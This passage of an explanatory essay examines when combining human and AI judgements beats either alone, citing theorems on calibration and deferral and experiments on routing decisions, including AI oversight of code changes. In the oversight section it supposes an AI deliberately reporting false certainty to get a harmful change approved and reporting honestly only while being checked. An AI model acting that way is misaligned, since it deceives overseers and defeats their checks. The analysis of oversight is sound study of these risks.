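If a hospital has outcomes for many patients whom both agents judged, it can estimate the joint distribution of their reports and the outcome. For each pair of reports, it answers yes if at least half of the past patients with that pair were ill. Once the estimates are accurate enough, this rule is at least as accurate as either agent, because it picks the more likely answer for each pair, and following the doctor or the AI also assigns an answer to each pair.

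The hospital can also use information about the patients themselves. Peng and colleagues cite a method by Alur, Raghavan and Shah, who look for groups of cases that one agent cannot tell apart and check whether the other agent's judgement helps within them. In the 64-patient example, the AI gives 0.9 to 30 patients in group B and cannot tell which of them are ill. The doctor gives 1 to the 27 ill patients and 0.4 to the 3 healthy ones. From past outcomes, the hospital would learn to rely on the doctor for this group.

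In learning to defer, a system learns which cases to leave to the model and which to pass to a person. The best policy is to pass a case to the person when the person is more likely than the model to be right, given the information the system has about the case. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that a calibrated system achieves this only if it can distinguish the cases in which the person is better from those in which the model is better. The more specialised the person's expertise, the more information the system needs about it. In the extreme, the system would have so much information that it might not need the person.

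People often have information that the system lacks. Suppose that for some type of case the model is right 75% of the time. A doctor who can also see how the patient behaves is right 90% of the time in half of these cases and 50% of the time in the other half. The system cannot tell the halves apart, so it compares the model with the doctor's average of 70% and gives every case to the model. A system with the doctor's information would send the first half to the doctor and be right 82.5% of the time overall. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that no amount of training can close this kind of gap if the system cannot observe the missing information.

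### Exchanging predictions

A doctor and an AI can use each other's hidden information without the doctor explaining what was worrying about a patient's mood or smell, or the AI sharing its data. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) designed a procedure in which two parties take turns predicting the same outcome. Each sees the other's latest prediction and can revise its own, and both learn the true outcome before the next case.

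The procedure requires each party's predictions to be as accurate as those of the best model in a chosen class that uses only that party's information. This must hold separately for every combination of the party's own prediction and the other's previous one, not just on average. Collina and colleagues proved that the final predictions then have nearly as low a squared error as the best model in a class that uses both parties' information, such as all linear models of a limited size. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the sequence of cases. It does not conflict with Theorem 1, because the parties learn from outcomes, use their own evidence when they revise, and aim for a low squared error instead of a high share of correct decisions.

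The proof also requires that whenever a model with all the information can predict better than a constant, a model with only one party's information can too, at least slightly. Collina and colleagues give an example in which this fails. Alice and Bob each see the result of a separate fair coin toss, and the outcome is yes if the results differ. Each gives a probability of 1/2 whatever their own coin shows, so they agree immediately and learn nothing from each other's predictions. If they told each other what their coins showed, they would know the outcome.

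## What does the theorem imply for people who check AI decisions?

Peng and colleagues write about doctors, judges and lenders who use algorithms to predict outcomes, such as whether a borrower will repay. They do not discuss the oversight of advanced AI, in which people check an AI's answers or actions before anyone relies on them, so applying the theorem to oversight is an inference. But the decision often has the same form. Suppose an AI writes changes to a company's software. A human reviewer and a second AI each estimate the probability that a change is harmful, and the company has to decide whether to block it. Theorem 1 covers any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into that decision.

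### Three ways to organise the checking

Reviewers often see the AI's probability before they decide. Peng and colleagues say that this resembles their setup, because the two judgements may not be independent and their joint distribution is unknown. A reviewer's fixed habit, such as averaging the AI's probability with their own, is a combination rule, and in some setting it will be less accurate than both the reviewer alone and the AI alone.

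Many reviewers do more than combine the AI's probability with their own. If the AI gives a 0.9 probability of harm to a change that looked harmless, the reviewer may reread the code and find the flaw. The decision then depends on the code as well as the two probabilities, so Theorem 1 does not apply. Rereading may well help, but it isn't guaranteed to.

The company could instead send each change to whichever party is more confident, meaning the one that gives a higher probability to its own answer. The following example has 400 changes, half of them harmful.

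| Changes | AI's confidence | AI right | Reviewer's confidence | Reviewer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90% | 180 | 75% | 190 |
| 200 | 60% | 120 | 75% | 110 |

If each party's mistakes fall equally on harmful and harmless changes, both are calibrated, and each is right about 300 changes. Following the more confident party means using the AI for the first group and the reviewer for the second, which gets only 290 right. The company gets the same result if it uses only the AI's confidence and sends the reviewer every change below, say, 70%. The AI's low confidence shows that it is weak on the second group, but not that the reviewer is stronger there.

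In the third arrangement, one party decides and the other overrules only obvious errors. This is safe if the second party is calibrated and overrules only when certain. Peng and colleagues give the example of tennis line calls, where officials sometimes defer to an algorithm that is certain.

Tennis also shows how hard it is to meet that condition exactly. Since 2006, players at many tournaments have been able to challenge a call, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye can then overrule the umpire. *Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hawk-Eye has an average error of 3.6 mm, so it may be wrong about a ball that lands a millimetre from the line. The paper also reports that after challenges were introduced, umpires made 8% fewer mistakes on balls within 100 mm of the line, but 34% more on balls that were out by less than 20 mm. They had become more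 reluctant to call a ball out, because a wrong "out" call stops the point and play cannot resume. The theorem takes each party's judgements as given, but the prospect of being overruled changed the umpires' judgements. A company would therefore have to measure its reviewers' accuracy under the arrangement it plans to use.

Software companies have nothing as precise as Hawk-Eye. If an AI reports certainty but is right only 95% of the time, letting it overrule the reviewer is no safer than letting it overrule the doctor at 0.95. An AI might report false certainty by mistake, because it is badly calibrated, or deliberately, to get a harmful change approved. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, warn that AI systems might become able to sabotage the rating of AI outputs. Checking such a system's calibration in advance would not be enough if it reported honestly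 only during the check. Letting the human overrule the AI is safer than the reverse, although people who feel certain are sometimes wrong.

### Experiments in which people had the last word

Most experiments have tested the first arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and decides. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Combinations did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the human and the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss occurred mainly in tasks where people chose between fixed options.

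The result depended heavily on whether the human or the AI was better alone. When the human was better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and an AI with the same accuracy for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI's advice 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI's advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

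These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, but the pattern has persisted. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI and found that humans working with AI did better than humans alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). Results were better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. AI systems searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the direction of the results is more reliable than the exact figures.

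Peng and colleagues cite the 2024 review as evidence that complementarity is rare in practice. The review is weaker evidence for the theorem's claim, which is about combinations that do worse than both the person and the AI. In the hotel-review task, for example, the combination did worse than the AI but much better than people alone. The review's pooled averages cannot show how often combinations do worse than both.

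A reanalysis of the same studies fits the theorem better. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reports that most of the experiments never told participants whether their decisions were right. Combinations tended to beat the better of the human and the AI alone when participants saw both the AI's explanations and the outcomes, and to do worse than it when they saw explanations without outcomes. Feedback lets people learn when the AI is right and they are wrong, which they cannot learn from calibration. But these comparisons are between different studies, so something other than feedback may explain the difference.

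### Experiments with routing

Routing takes the choice between human and AI away from the participant. Jain and colleagues tested it on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, which raters had to classify as accurate or inaccurate. An AI with a search engine rated each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable ratings that matched the most common one. The AI classified 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters.

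Jain and colleagues then used the human vote wherever the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. On these 280 sentences, the humans were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so accuracy on the whole set rose to 89.3%. This is complementarity. However, they chose the threshold because accuracy peaked around it on the same sentences, so the result probably overstates the gain slightly. A range of other thresholds also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

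They also tested ways of helping the human raters with these difficult sentences. Showing the AI's verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence made people more likely to repeat its mistakes. Showing only search results and quotations raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, but had no significant effect where it was wrong. Routing reached 91.3% accuracy when it used majority votes from raters who had this help. When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with more practised raters, routing still beat both the AI and the raters, but the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made the raters less accurate.

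Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for the same gain on a wider range of tasks. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and detecting deception. More than 420 people took part, and the AI was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They left out one source on which the AI was almost always right, then used 40% of the remaining questions to calibrate the confidences and choose thresholds, and the other 952 for testing.

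The table shows the results of three routing methods on all the test questions and on 122 questions where the AI was least confident.

| Method | When it uses the human answer | All, majority vote | All, individual answers | Low confidence, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | always | 49.9% | 43.5% | 35.2% |
| AI alone | never | 68.9% | 68.9% | 37.7% |
| One threshold | AI's confidence is low | 69.2% | 69.1% | 40.2% |
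| Two thresholds | AI's confidence is low and the human's is high | 69.3% | 69.2% | 36.1% |
| Threshold and comparison | AI's confidence is low and no higher than the human's | 69.3% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

The best gain over the AI on the full set was 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so the gain may be due to chance.

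A fourth method follows whichever party has the higher calibrated confidence, so it is the closest match to the theorem. Its success depended on how the people and the AI worked together. On the low-confidence questions, Xu and colleagues found that it improved the majority-vote results when people worked unaided or saw suggestions from the AI. It did not beat both parties when people answered only parts of a question and the AI assembled the final answer.

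The AI was wrong and the humans right on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect routing could have added only about nine percentage points. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. In Jain's experiment, the humans did clearly better than the AI on the questions where it was least confident, but in Xu's they did slightly worse.

The problem was most serious on the three sets of questions about deception, which are the closest to AI oversight. On these, the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. Such an AI can still be calibrated, just as a doctor can be calibrated by giving every patient the hospital's overall rate of illness. On one of these sets, in which an AI may be pursuing a hidden agenda, the humans were right 83.3% of the time and the AI 81.7%. The humans could have helped, because they caught manipulation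 while the AI caught technical threats. But none of the three methods in the table improved on the AI's 81.7% when using unaided human answers.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. On the low-confidence questions, this raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but the 5.3-point rise on questions it had answered wrongly was not statistically significant. Oversight is meant to catch the AI's errors, but people improved mainly by adopting its correct answers.

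### Why shared errors matter

The guarantee that Byun and Wilder proved, mentioned earlier, depends on how the human's errors are related to the AI's. In their basic model, the human's estimate H and the AI's estimate A of an unknown quantity θ are

H = aθ + human error, A = cθ + AI error.

The errors are normally distributed, and the scale is set so that H is the best estimate of θ for someone who sees only H. The decision maker does not know how closely A tracks θ. Scientists might be in this position after asking a language model to forecast many experiments they can't afford to run.

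The decision maker first works out what A would normally be, given H, then sets the estimate slightly above H if A is higher than that, and slightly below H if A is lower. This works if a surprisingly high A usually means that H was too low.

Negatively correlated errors ensure that raising the human's estimate H helps when the AI's estimate A is surprisingly high, provided that A tracks the true value θ at least a little. A may be high because θ is higher than H suggests, in which case H is too low. A may also be high because the AI has overestimated θ, but the human tends to underestimate when the AI overestimates, so H is again likely to be too low. If the errors are positively correlated, the human tends to overestimate when the AI does, and raising H could make it worse.

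Some positive correlation is still acceptable. Let δ be the lowest possible covariance between A and θ, and γ the highest possible covariance between the two errors. Byun and Wilder proved that a guaranteed improvement of this kind exists if and only if

γ < δ × Var(H | θ)/Var(H).

The fraction on the right is the share of the variation in θ that the human's estimate leaves unexplained, so the more accurate the human is, the smaller the shared error must be for the guarantee to hold. If δ is 0.4, γ must be below 0.1 when the human's estimate explains 75% of the variation, and below 0.02 when it explains 95%.

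Byun and Wilder extend the approach to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fund an experiment. Their rule overrules the human only when even a cautious estimate of the chance of success supports doing so, and its expected payoff is never lower than that of the human alone. The rule can overrule the human without certainty because the decision maker has information that Theorem 1 does not assume. This result does not guarantee that the combination beats the AI alone.

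Using GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, Byun and Wilder found that AI and human errors had a correlation of 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions, and 0.216 on forecasts of 43 social science experiments. They tried several prompts designed to make the AI's errors differ from the humans'. Only one, which asked for contrarian reasoning, produced a negative correlation, and only on the social science experiments. Combining those forecasts with the human ones reduced the squared error by about 6%. On ForecastBench, the same prompt lowered the correlation to 0.498, and combining the forecasts barely improved on the humans' own.

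### Separating the theorem from other explanations

Theorem 1 does not establish how often a fixed rule fails, so it cannot be used to predict any of these averages. The failure it describes can occur even when a computer applies the rule perfectly. Human bias and weak partners can also cause disappointing results.

In the hotel-review task, participants would have been right 73% of the time if they had always followed the AI, but they were right only 69% of the time, which suggests that the problem lay in their judgement. Vaccaro and colleagues note that people sometimes rely on AI too much and sometimes too little. People can also double count evidence by treating the AI's advice as new when it partly rests on what they have already seen. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes research by Moehring suggesting that a slightly weaker AI can sometimes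 help a team more if it learned from information that the human doesn't have.

When Xu's experiment routed unaided answers, the participants had not seen the AI's answers, and an algorithm chose between the human's answer and the AI's. Bias in using the AI's advice therefore cannot explain the small gain. The humans were 19 points behind the AI overall, which limited the possible gain to about nine points. The routing methods gained less than half a point, because confidence did not show who was right when the human and the AI disagreed. The theorem depends on the same kind of missing information, but the experiment does not test it directly, since Xu and colleagues used known outcomes to set their thresholds.

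### Complementarity as a goal

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that complementarity should not be the standard for judging human–AI teams. They object that it has no clear theoretical basis, and that nobody can measure it until the outcomes are known, so it does not help with the decision at hand. It also measures only relative accuracy, so a human and an AI that are both inaccurate can achieve it by being slightly less inaccurate together. Nor does it account for the size of the gain or the effort required. A forensic examiner might spend hours checking their conclusions against a voice-recognition tool's output for a tiny improvement, while the backlog of court cases grows.

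Ferrario and colleagues propose treating a record of complementarity as one piece of evidence that a team is reliable, in the ordinary sense that it usually gives adequate answers. Other evidence would include testing under realistic conditions, staff training and monitoring after updates. A team can be reliable in this sense without complementarity. If an AI is always right, no team can beat it, but a team that always follows it is also always right. They therefore advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement.

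The advice to regulators is sound, and the argument for it holds even if the AI is imperfect. A complementarity requirement would penalise a company for improving its AI until its reviewers had nothing to add.

However, the theorem implies that a team's past success may not carry over to new cases. Averaging beat both agents in the heart-and-lung hospital but did worse than both among the 64 patients, although the agents were calibrated each time. Testing the human and the AI separately may not reveal such a change, so the monitoring that Ferrario and colleagues recommend would have to record both parties' judgements on the same cases.

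Comparing the team with its better member is still a useful test, even if beating that member is a poor goal. In the hotel-review experiment, people's accuracy rose from 55% to 69% with the AI's help, but the AI alone reached 73%. Without the comparison, the researchers might have seen only the improvement. A company that finds its reviewers are lowering accuracy needs another reason to keep them, such as the risk that the AI will one day try to deceive the company.
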